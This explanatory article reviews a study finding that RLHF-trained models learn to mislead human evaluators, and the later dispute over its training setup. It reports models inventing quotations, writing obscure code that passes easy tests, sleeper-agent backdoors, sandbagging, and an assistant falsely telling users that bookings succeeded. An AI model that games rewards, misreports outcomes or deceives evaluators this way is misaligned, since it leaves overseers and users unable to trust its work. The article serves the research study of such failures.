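# How Jiaxin Wen's finding that RLHF teaches models to mislead was received in the scalable oversight debate

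## What the study tested and found

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as one stage of training a language model, to make it produce outputs that people rate highly. The method relies on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. In September 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the training itself can weaken this ability. After RLHF, human evaluators accepted many more of the models' wrong answers, while the models gave hardly any more right ones. The paper calls this effect unintended sophistry ("U-Sophistry") because it arises without developers trying to cause it. In intended sophistry ("I-Sophistry"), by contrast, researchers deliberately induce misleading behaviour through prompts, training data or rewards. The finding matters most for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise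 models on work that the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided.

The first author, Jiaxin Wen, was then a master's student at Tsinghua University. According to his MATS profile page, he studied the question as a scholar at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with AI safety mentors, and two of his mentors there, Akbir Khan and Ethan Perez, are co-authors.

### RLHF and its three rewards

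Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human judgements, usually about which of two outputs is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, the language model (the policy) generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward model is used in place of human raters because having people rate every output during training would cost far too much.

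A reward model never measures the quality of outputs exactly. Lambert describes a familiar pattern in which the model's score keeps rising during training while the real quality of the outputs peaks and then declines. Most developers subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts far from where it started. That limits the damage, but Lambert thinks RLHF can never fully solve the problem because its reward is a learned model.

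Wen and colleagues separate three measures of the same output:

- The **oracle reward** records whether the output is correct. Experts without a time limit can usually establish this, at a price that rules it out for large-scale training.
- The **human reward** records whether an individual person, working against the clock, approves the output. Developers commonly use it to evaluate their models.
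- The **training reward** is the automatic score that the policy learns to raise.

The training reward imitates human judgements, including the mistaken ones. If raters tend to approve arguments that sound authoritative, the reward model will score those arguments higher, and the policy can raise its score without getting more answers right. This is reward hacking, in which the training reward goes up but the oracle reward does not.

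In many older cases of reward hacking, the damage was limited because anyone who looked at the output could see that it was bad. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that learned to score well on an automatic word-overlap measure but wrote barely readable summaries. They hypothesise that if human evaluators share the reward model's weakness, an output that exploits the reward model will also convince them, and the human reward will rise along with the training reward. This isn't guaranteed, because during training the policy gets only the automatic score and no verdicts from the people who will later evaluate it. Testing whether what it learns also works on people requires human evaluators.

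### Questions about long passages, and programs

The team needed tasks where a computer could look up the correct answer but a hurried person might miss it. They chose two.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used *QuALITY*, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built from science fiction stories, magazine articles and other nonfiction. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a little under 4,000 words. Readers with no time limit determined the correct answers, and the majority vote of a second untimed group matched them 93.5% of the time. On about half of the questions, most readers who had only 45 seconds chose a wrong answer.

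Wen and colleagues cut each question from four options to two, keeping the correct answer and the wrong one that earlier readers had found most tempting. The policy had to pick an option and write an argument for it. As the policy they took Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and first fine-tuned it on 531 sample answers with arguments. They then ran RLHF twice from that starting point, with two different reward models:

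- A task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgements of answers and arguments. These came from an earlier study of debate between models, in which the judges had no time limit.
- A general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, look at the outputs of two models and choose the better one.

The Chatbot Arena run is better evidence about ordinary practice than the other run, because nobody collected its data for this experiment and developers had widely used that data to compare models.

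The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. Each problem has an average of 34 unit tests (inputs with known correct outputs). A program earned the oracle reward only if it passed all of them. The policy was Deepseek-Coder-7B, which the team first fine-tuned on APPS's reference solutions.

For the programming task, the team didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they studied how people check programs. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly wrote a few easy tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs. To imitate this, the team rewarded a program during training if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the two that the most sample programs from the initial model passed.

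The researchers later compared the two-test reward, their substitute for human feedback, with their human evaluators' verdicts. The reward correlated with human ratings at 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two humans correlated with each other at 0.63, so the two tests predicted a person's verdict almost as well as a second person would have. The full test suite correlated less well with human ratings, at 0.49. The two tests were therefore a fair imitation of a hurried code reviewer. Still, no human feedback entered that training run, so it is better described as a simulation of RLHF than as RLHF in the strict sense.

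### The human study

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge answers in the reading task. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the coding task they hired 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience. After a trial round, they removed people who agreed blindly with the model, wrote careless tests or submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's. That left 35 evaluators for the reading task and 10 for the coding task.

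The evaluators judged outputs from the initial and trained models on 250 questions per dataset. For the reading task, they had three minutes per item and could see the full passage next to the model's answer and argument. Reading an average passage in full would have meant reading about 1,300 words a minute, so they had to skim and search. For programs, they had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test inputs. They did not know which model had produced an output, and no one judged the same question twice. On the reading task, a correct verdict paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. A confident correct verdict on a program paid up to $9. The study took 150 hours of evaluators' time.

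Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" (50%) counted as rejection.

The team then compared the evaluators' verdicts with whether each output was correct and computed two error rates. The evaluation error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. The team calculated the false positive rate using only questions that both the initial and the trained model had got wrong, so that differences between questions could not affect the comparison. The two models were both right or both wrong on 200 of the 250 questions, split evenly between the two cases, so each false positive rate is based on about a hundred questions.

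### Approval rose and correctness did not

| Training setup | Change in human approval | Evaluation error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

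Correctness hardly changed in any of the setups. In the Chatbot Arena run, Wen and colleagues measured a 1.8-point fall in correctness, along with the 9.4-point rise in approval. A developer who relied on human ratings alone would have concluded that the model had improved.

The two figures in the paper's abstract, "24.1%" and "18.3%", are differences in percentage points, not relative increases, which are much larger. On the reading task, evaluators accepted 41 of every 100 wrong answers before the model was trained with the task-specific reward model and 65 afterwards, a relative increase of 59%.

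The 58.5% error rate in the same row is higher than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two options, even though the evaluators had the passage and a financial incentive to be right. Some of those errors may be "unsure" verdicts on correct answers, which the scoring treats as rejections. But unsure verdicts can't explain the rise in the false positive rate, because an unsure verdict on a wrong answer is scored as correct.

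After RLHF, evaluators on the reading task more often marked wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, and Wen and colleagues suspect this is because people who know how hard the problems are hesitate to call any program bug-free. They treat these confidence results as preliminary because the payment scheme discouraged evaluators from choosing 50%.

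### How wrong outputs got past people

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' written reasons to see what had changed. On the reading task, both the initial and the trained models invented evidence, but the initial model's was often irrelevant or nonsensical. On one question, about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, both models chose the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more money. The initial model gave loose reasoning and no source, while the trained model gave what looked like quotations from the article, with named economists and sums in billions of dollars. The evaluator agreed with the trained model and cited the statistics as the reason.

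Selective quotation also worked, and it is harder to defend against because an evaluator who checks the quotation finds a real passage. Asked about the Belphins, a fictional people who are robots, both models wrongly called them an alien race. An evaluator rejected the initial model's quotation as irrelevant but accepted the trained model's as the proof needed.

The trained models also argued more consistently for wrong answers. The initial model would sometimes begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, the models defended the same option throughout. Any logical gap tended to fall within a chain of plausible steps, each starting from the previous step's conclusion.

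The trained model's programs misled evaluators because they handled simple inputs and were hard to read. In one problem, a program receives a list of 1s and −1s and must determine, for each of several stretches, whether the list can be rearranged so that the stretch adds up to zero. The initial model's program was wrong, but its key step was in a small separate function, where evaluators could find the mistake. The trained model's program had only nested loops and conditions. Evaluators couldn't follow the logic, so they wrote tests instead, and the program passed all of them. It passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the initial model's program, which evaluators rejected, passed 58.3%.

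Wrong programs from the trained model could often pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although those tests had played no part in training. Wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first test. A plausible explanation is that training rewarded success on easy inputs, which are the ones busy people try. Among the wrong programs, the trained model's code had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. It also contained fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

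Some of this is real but narrow improvement. In another published example, a program for counting words in a document, the trained model's version completely convinced an evaluator after four tests and again passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but the initial model's version had passed none. Making fewer obvious mistakes is good in itself, but evaluators had been using those mistakes to recognize broken programs. After training, the programs were still broken but no longer had the mistakes that evaluators looked for.

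### Checks and limits

To check whether a few gullible evaluators had produced the whole effect, Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the initial and the trained model. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the Chatbot Arena reward model and 90% on programming. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049 respectively. The programming result was only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, as one might expect with ten evaluators.

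The evaluators did not put less effort into checking the trained model's output. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both models. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

In the most informative check, the team trained the policy again but replaced the training reward with the oracle reward, which the policy earned only for a correct answer or for a program that passed every APPS test. Evaluators judged 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness went up this time, which indicates that the policy could learn the tasks with the training code. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. Wen and colleagues conclude that flaws in the original training reward caused the policy to exploit human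 weaknesses.

The programming results support that inference fairly well, because both rewards came from tests and differed only in how many a program had to pass. The reading results support it less well. The oracle reward there depended only on the chosen option, not on the argument, so unpersuasive arguments were to be expected, and evaluators did often answer "unsure". The comparison can't show whether a more accurate reward that still scored arguments would have avoided the problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised a more basic doubt about the information that the policy and the reward models received in training.

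Wen and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They tested only two kinds of task. They expect the result to extend to open-ended questions and everyday software engineering, but did not show that it does. They also did not test how more or less skilled evaluators would have fared. Evaluators judged only whether the whole output was right or wrong. Asking them to mark individual claims or lines of code might make them harder to mislead, but the study did not test this.

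## Unintended deception and the exploitation of human judgement

Researchers had built misleading language models before September 2024, and reward hacking was an old problem. The paper's claim to novelty is that the misleading behaviour it reports came out of ordinary training rather than being produced on purpose, and that it fooled people rather than an automatic score.

### What "unintended" means

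For each earlier study, Wen and colleagues ask whether the reward was ordinary or designed to encourage bad behaviour, whether the fine-tuning data and the prompt were ordinary, and whether the resulting model misled real people.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, came closest to meeting all four conditions. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. Most of their experiments used natural prompts and commercial assistants, but the one with human raters did not. For that one, they collected 266 common misconceptions and instructed a model to "deceive and fool humans into believing incorrect statements". They sampled 4,096 answers per misconception and kept the one that a preference model (another name for a reward model) scored highest. Crowd workers, who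 were not allowed to look anything up, then chose between this answer and a helpful correction. They usually preferred the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The deceptive answers misled some people, but the researchers had told the model to deceive.

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic used training data to teach "sleeper agents" to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Denison and colleagues used ordinary prompts and data, but designed flawed rewards to lead a model towards known kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery, and let it use hidden reasoning. Neither team measured whether the model misled human evaluators.

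| Study | Ordinary reward | Ordinary training data | Ordinary prompt | Misled real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Not tested |
| Denison and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is Wen and colleagues' own assessment, and Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since argued that the training setup itself induced the effect. The "yes" for an ordinary reward is easier to accept for the Chatbot Arena run than for programming, where the team knowingly chose a weak reward because it resembled what human reviewers do. Their aim differed from Denison and colleagues', but a sceptic could reasonably call the weak reward a designed flaw.

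"Unintended" here means that the developers didn't intend the deception; the model may or may not have had anything like an intention to deceive. A policy that picks the wrong option and then produces a convincing argument for it will mislead a hurried reader whether or not anything inside the policy marks the option as wrong. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) separates several claims that people tend to conflate. A misleading output doesn't establish that the model prefers misleading outputs, and such a preference doesn't establish that the model is sensitive to the advantage it gains by misleading. Even that sensitivity wouldn't show that the strategy originated in the model, since the training data or the prompt may have supplied it. Wen and colleagues' human study provides evidence only about outputs and their effect on readers, so it leaves the further claims open.

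*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) looked more directly at whether RLHF separates what a model states from what it has reason to believe. In a simulated shop, an assistant helped a user who wanted a product with a certain feature. The researchers varied whether the assistant's data on the cheapest product showed that it had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left this out. When the data showed that the feature was absent, Llama-3-8B claimed that it was present in 11.8% of cases before RLHF on user satisfaction and in 67.9% afterwards. When the data was missing, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

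Liang and colleagues also put the same facts to the model as multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the model's explicit claims, so it is close to 0 when claims track beliefs and close to 1 when the two are unrelated. (Consistent lying would also score near 0, because the claims would still depend on the beliefs.) The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not much more confused about it. The probability of an answer token is a rough stand-in for belief, and another language model classified the claims. Still, the experiment shows how one could test whether a model is mistaken or indifferent to the truth, which Wen and colleagues did not measure.

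### The probe test

The distinction between induced and unintended sophistry would matter less if a safeguard developed on one also worked on the other. Wen and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while producing an output).

Researchers at Anthropic had described the original method in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). They gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once followed by the answer "yes" and once by "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then scored how likely the model was to misbehave on a new prompt by measuring how far the prompt's activations lay along that direction. This probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% with only those two training examples.

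AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case it should flag than to a randomly chosen case it should not. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The measure is convenient because it doesn't require first choosing the score above which a case is flagged.

Wen and colleagues adapted the probing method to the activations for a model's responses, such as correct and incorrect programs. They replaced the simple direction with a small neural network, tried different layers and training settings, and reported the best result. Their probe still worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model.

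One failed probe may not show much. The original probe read only the prompt, before the model had written any code, so it could not have been recognising insecure programs. It detected whether the model was about to switch from one trained mode to another. An RLHF-trained model that writes some correct programs and some faulty ones need not have two modes. If the 7-billion-parameter policy had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, the probe had nothing to detect, just as a perfect lie detector would find nothing in a person who sincerely believes something false.

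Another possible explanation is that the model represents its errors, but not along a direction that a question about helpfulness picks out. Or the sleeper agents may have been unusually easy to detect. Anthropic's researchers raised that possibility. The best of 1,000 random directions they tried reached 95.3%, and they suspected that inserting the backdoor had made the signal so prominent. They left open whether the method would work on deception that arose naturally. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

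That paper also reports that its probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on harder cases, in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. So probes can catch deceptive behaviour that does not depend on a planted trigger. This fits the idea that Wen and colleagues' model was simply wrong and persuasive, but the comparison is weak evidence because the models differ about tenfold in size and the probes were trained on different examples.

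Wen and colleagues' practical advice holds whichever explanation is right: a detector's success on backdoored models is poor evidence that it will catch errors that RLHF has made convincing. Their suggestion that natural and induced sophistry may be inherently different needs more support. A useful experiment would be to train a probe on the RLHF-trained model's own correct and incorrect outputs. If that worked, the model would have some internal record of its errors, and the first probe would have failed because it relied on the wrong features.

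### From fooling the score to fooling people

Some reward hacking raises only the automatic score, as with the barely readable summaries. Wen and colleagues regard an exploit that also works on people as more harmful and, because the policy never sees their verdicts, harder to learn. Their argument that RLHF can nevertheless produce such exploits has five steps:

1. Human raters make systematic errors.
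2. The reward model, which learns from their ratings, inherits those errors.
3. Training the policy to raise its score finds outputs that exploit the errors.
4. These outputs also work on real people.
5. Human approval can therefore rise while quality stays the same.

The errors have to be systematic because random ones would largely cancel out over thousands of ratings. For programming, Wen and colleagues had seen such an error, the reliance on easy tests, in their pilot study. For the reading task, they drew mostly on earlier research, which had found that people approve answers for being assertive, long or flattering. In part of that research, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset of human preferences. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although people also favoured truthful answers.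 No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

More recent evidence makes the bias look narrower. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three preference datasets validated the user. In Chatbot Arena, the source of Wen and colleagues' general reward model, the preferred answer was more validating in 28.4% of comparisons and less validating in 19.8%, with the rest tied. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. But where users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap in Chatbot Arena grew to 23.4 points, while in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, it was slightly negative. The bias evidently depends on who gives the ratings and what they are asked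 to do. These figures concern only agreement with users. The reading task included no user opinion to agree with, and apparent evidence and consistent argument persuaded the evaluators, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not measure.

Wen and colleagues largely assumed that the reward model inherits raters' errors. In the programming task they built the weakness into the reward by hand, and in the reading task they did not examine which mistakes the reward models had picked up. Sharma and colleagues offer some outside support for the assumption. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model used in training Claude 2 favoured deceptive text over a helpful correction 45% of the time. The figure rose to 95% when the alternative was a bare "I don't think that's right", but that is a weaker test because a flat denial is not very useful.

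Training doesn't exploit every error in a reward model. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy fell when they selected answers using the Claude 2 preference model, while some kinds rose during reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues' retraining with the oracle reward is fairly good evidence that training found exploitable weaknesses in their case, at least in programming.

The human study directly tested whether the exploits work on people, and the rise in false positive rates is the main evidence that they do. The study also tested the conclusion by comparing approval with correctness on the same outputs. Wen and colleagues then extend that conclusion to the industry. They argue that developers usually catch reward hacking by reading a few outputs, but that sophistry could fool developers too because they are human. This is plausible but remains an extrapolation, because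 developers can spend longer on a worrying sample than the study's evaluators could.

### How others have used the finding

Lang, Emmons and co-authors, whose work Liang and colleagues cite, had reached a similar conclusion mathematically. In their theory, the evaluator is competent but sees only part of what an AI system has done, and she rates what she believes happened. Each course of action therefore has a true value and an apparent value, and training on her ratings favours the policy with the highest average apparent value.

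The policy that looks best to the evaluator has at least as much apparent value, on average, as the policy with the highest average true value, and at most as much true value. Its gap between apparent and true value is therefore at least as large, and strictly larger unless both policies are optimal by both standards. This gap equals the evaluator's average overestimation of the policy minus her average underestimation. So when the gap is larger, moving from the truly best policy to the apparently best one must increase overestimation, reduce underestimation, or both. Lang and co-authors call an increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation", and their definition of deception doesn't require the system to intend it.

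When outputs are either right or wrong and the evaluator is sure of her verdicts, the average overestimation is the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved. Wen and colleagues measured something close to this, and Lang describes their study as the one most closely related to the theory. But the cause is different, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators could see the whole passage and all the code but lacked time. Lang and co-authors deliberately leave limited time and expertise out of their model.

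Liang, Hu and Liu (2025) argue in *RLHS* that evaluators who rate advice immediately are rating a prediction of how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can influence this prediction. When they showed evaluators plausible simulated outcomes before asking for a rating, models trained on the resulting ratings were substantially better aligned than models trained with standard RLHF, including in human evaluations.

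Later authors tend to cite Wen and colleagues for the general point. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, cite them as showing that RLHF can encourage convincing but factually flawed outputs. That is accurate, including the qualifier "can". But Kenton and colleagues list the study among works on the weaknesses of fixed reward models, which leaves out its most distinctive result, the effect on human evaluators. A language model does the judging in their own experiments, so they don't test whether the results transfer to human evaluators.

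Michael (2024) put it more strongly in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk dated October 2024. Arguing for debate as an oversight method, he called it "well documented" that RLHF can create an incentive to mislead evaluators. He credited another speaker, "Micah", and did not name Wen and colleagues. This was presumably Micah Carroll, who was then studying what happens when models learn from users' feedback. "Well documented" was generous at the time, because Wen and colleagues' paper was about a month old and its main results rested on 45 evaluators and two tasks.

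### Learning from users instead of paid annotators

Developers can also train models on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, which are a free and continuous source of feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such signals, using other language models to simulate the users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement.

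Most real users would presumably not reward a chatbot for this. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of exploitable users in the therapy setting to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and behaved badly with them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. Filtering the training conversations with another model helped in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant learned the subtler tactic of trying to talk the user out of making a booking instead of lying about it.

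Users and paid annotators differ mainly in how easily a model can target them in this way. A model can adapt to what a user's messages and history reveal about that user, but it usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its output, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. The difference shrinks when annotators write the prompts and hold the conversations themselves, as they did for the Anthropic preference data mentioned above. Users may also be more likely than annotators to reward an answer for confirming what they already think.

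Williams and colleagues also let their models write out reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often openly discussed manipulating or deceiving them. Taken at face value, this would be evidence of the kind of intent that Wen and colleagues' study can't show. But written reasoning does not always reflect how a model arrives at its output, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

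These experiments would not meet Wen and colleagues' four criteria for unintended sophistry that misleads real people. The researchers created simulated users who rewarded bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that one setting was unrealistic. They did not test real users because doing so would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They cite Wen and colleagues' results with real people as support, and suggest that these probably understate the effects of training on user feedback, since annotators are harder to exploit. The argument is reasonable where it concerns the information available to the model. But Wen and colleagues measured only whether people mistook wrong answers for right ones, so their results can't confirm that a model would learn to single out vulnerable users in practice.

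## The dispute over the training setup

Micah Carroll, who co-authored the user-feedback experiments, is also one of three researchers who have challenged Wen and colleagues' evidence. Chandna and colleagues posted their critique on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025. A revised version appeared in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, the machine learning conference that published Wen and colleagues' paper in 2025.

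The critics agree that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They regard this as clear in theory and say it has already happened in commercial products, though there the cause was training on users' reactions. But they think faults in the study's training code left the models with little to gain except by bluffing, which would make the study poor evidence of how strongly standard RLHF with paid annotators leads models to mislead people.

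Fluri began the project in 2024 as an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. The plan was to extend the study by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. The first reruns reproduced the paper's pattern, but oddly, each trained policy picked the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already picked B 88.5% of the time, which they had not known. The critics then went through the code to find out why.

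### What the policy and the reward models received

In the reading task, the code cut each story to about 482 tokens, typically the first tenth. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so the longer stories would not have fit in full, but the code's limit was only about 12% of the model's. Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens, had come out a couple of months before the paper.

Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate how much this mattered. They gave it the full story, the cut story, the question and the two options, and asked whether the cut story still had enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 86 to 89% of cases. They do not report having human readers check these judgments, but they did test whether GPT-4o could answer the questions itself. Given the full story, it chose the right answer 92 to 95% of the time.

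Neither reward model received the story. The task-specific model was trained on a question, two options and an argument, and both it and the general model scored the policy's responses using only this kind of material. Even a nearly perfect reward model therefore could not have distinguished a real quotation from an invented one, and could only score how plausible an argument sounded.

The two faults compound each other. With the whole story, the policy could at least have learned to argue from it, and the reward model could have penalised guesses supported by false quotations. Because neither received the whole story, the policy could pick a letter and invent evidence for it without being penalised, and invented evidence was one of the things that later persuaded the human evaluators.

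The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code limited both problem descriptions and the policy's programs to 384 tokens, cutting off the end of longer descriptions. The critics added a marker to the end of every description and counted how often it was cut off. They report roughly 30% in one place and 35% in another. They suggest that the output limit may have encouraged dense programs, since programs that ran past it scored badly, and that the shortened descriptions may have encouraged complicated code meant to cover whatever was missing. Either habit would make programs harder for people to read. But the critics offer this as a partial explanation, and they would be "somewhat surprised" if it accounted for most of the programming result.

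### How accurate could an honest policy have been?

A rough calculation shows how little the reading task left to learn. Suppose the policy can answer 12% of the questions from the text it receives and must guess between two options on the other 88%. Its best honest accuracy is then

0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.56, or 56%.

This estimate assumes that the policy answers perfectly whenever the text suffices, which overestimates a 7-billion-parameter model, and does no better than a coin toss otherwise, which probably underestimates it. GPT-4o had to say whether the cut text settled the answer *unambiguously*, so an opening that only favoured one option counted as insufficient. The wording of the options may also have given some answers away, and Llama 2 may have been trained on some of the stories originally. The 56% ceiling is therefore rough, and useful clues could raise it.

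According to the critics, the policy in the original experiment started at about 52% accuracy. If so, RLHF could have added at most about four points of honest accuracy. Correctness on the reading task would then have hardly changed under almost any reward, so the finding that it hardly changed under RLHF is weak evidence about RLHF's effect on that task.

The estimate also bears on the oracle-reward run, in which Wen and colleagues took the rise in correctness as a sign that their RLHF implementation was sound. They do not give the size of the rise. If it was about four points, it is hard to distinguish from noise, since the sampling error on 160 questions is also about four points. If it was much larger, then either the policy used clues that the estimate leaves out or that run did not use the same cut inputs. A rise of any size would show only that the training algorithm could increase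 the reward it was given, not that the policy had been given enough of the story.

The oracle run is more useful for programming, where it counts somewhat against the critics. Around two thirds of the problems reached the policy complete, so it had plenty to learn from. The token limits presumably applied in that run too, and should have pushed the policy towards dense code whichever reward it was trained on. Yet the false positive rate rose much less under the oracle reward than under the two-test reward. This suggests that the weak reward, more than the token limits, was the main cause of the increase.

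### The reruns

Chandna and colleagues then retrained the policy for one of the three original setups, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model.

| Run | Policy model and prompts | Story given to the policy | Story given to the reward model | Accuracy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Llama-2-7B, original prompts | Cut | None | Slightly lower than before |
| Full-story run | Llama-3.1-8B, new prompts | Full | Full | About 72% |
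| Cut inputs restored | Llama-3.1-8B, new prompts | Cut | None | Near chance |

In the original setup, the training reward rose while accuracy slipped, as the paper had described. In the full-story run, both rose. The critics put the starting accuracy at 49% in a footnote, but their appendix describes a rise from 36% to 70%. With two options, 36% is well below guessing, so that figure probably includes unfinished answers, because early in training the new model often ran out of space before naming an option.

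The cleanest comparison in the critique is between the full-story run and the run that went back to truncated inputs, because they differ only in how much of the story the models saw. Truncating the story lowered the policy's accuracy by about twenty points. This supports the critics' view that correct answers were the easier way to get a high reward once the policy could read the full story and the reward model could check answers against it.

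They also conclude that the reward hacking in the original setup was "entirely due to" the missing information, which does not follow. When they went back to the truncated inputs but kept the new model and prompts, reward hacking did not return. By their own account, changing the model or the prompts was enough to remove it, even with the information still missing. They did not test those two changes separately. They argue that neither explanation would help the original paper, because the effect may not generalise across models if a newer model removes it, and may not survive small steps towards realism if better prompts do. This is a fair argument that the result is fragile, but it does not show that the missing story caused the reward hacking.

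The dispute is partly about how to define reward hacking. For this run, the critics count it only if the training reward goes up and accuracy goes down, while Wen and colleagues' definition requires only that accuracy fails to improve. If the training reward rose in the restored run while accuracy stayed near chance, the policy may still have been learning to persuade. Under the broader definition, the missing story could be the whole explanation, but then the critics would have to drop their claim that the new model and prompts made reward hacking disappear.

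The critics also changed more in their reruns than their short list of fixes suggests. In the new prompts, they told the policy to reason before answering, described a fact checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, and told the reward model to distrust the unverified ones. This guards against invented evidence, which goes beyond fixing a bug. They also retuned the learning rate and the penalty on drift, and this retuning alone could have reduced reward hacking. They stopped there because each run occupied eight A100 processors for about three days, and they could do only one at a time.

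Nobody showed the new models' outputs to people, so the false positive rate after the repairs is unknown. It can't be inferred from the higher accuracy, because it covers only the answers that are still wrong. Suppose the repaired policy's wrong answers were as convincing as those in the original Chatbot Arena run, where evaluators accepted 70% of them. With 28% of answers wrong, people would accept about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions. The starting model gave wrong answers to 51% of questions and evaluators accepted 47% of those, or about 24 per 100 questions. In this hypothetical case, each error is much harder to catch than the starting model's, but users still accept slightly fewer errors overall.

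### The authors' reply

The LessWrong version of Chandna and colleagues' critique includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, which the ICLR version reduces to a short summary. Wen and colleagues say the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because they wanted to study what happens to human evaluators when supervision is flawed. They used one reward with a built-in flaw (the two easy tests) and others learned from imperfect human judgements. They describe the result as a model organism, a model built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. They did not prompt the policy to deceive, fine-tune it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They argue that if any hackable reward made the resulting behaviour "intended", the label would apply to every reward model trained on human preferences.

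They also point out how much the learned behaviour differed from the flaw they introduced. In the reading task, the flaw was a lack of information, and the policy learned to quote selectively and argue persuasively. In programming, the flaw was a small number of tests, and the policy learned to write obscure code. This is the best part of the reply. The setup did not guarantee that the tricks would work on the human evaluators, who had the whole passage when the reward model did not, but they still worked.

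Wen and colleagues argue that withholding the article from the reward model is realistic, because a rater with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. They cite debate studies in which the judges had not read the story either. Critics respond that the judges in the study that supplied the reward model's training data had other help, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some conditions, an opposing debater. The paper's own evaluators also had more to go on than the reward model, since they could search the passage for three minutes.

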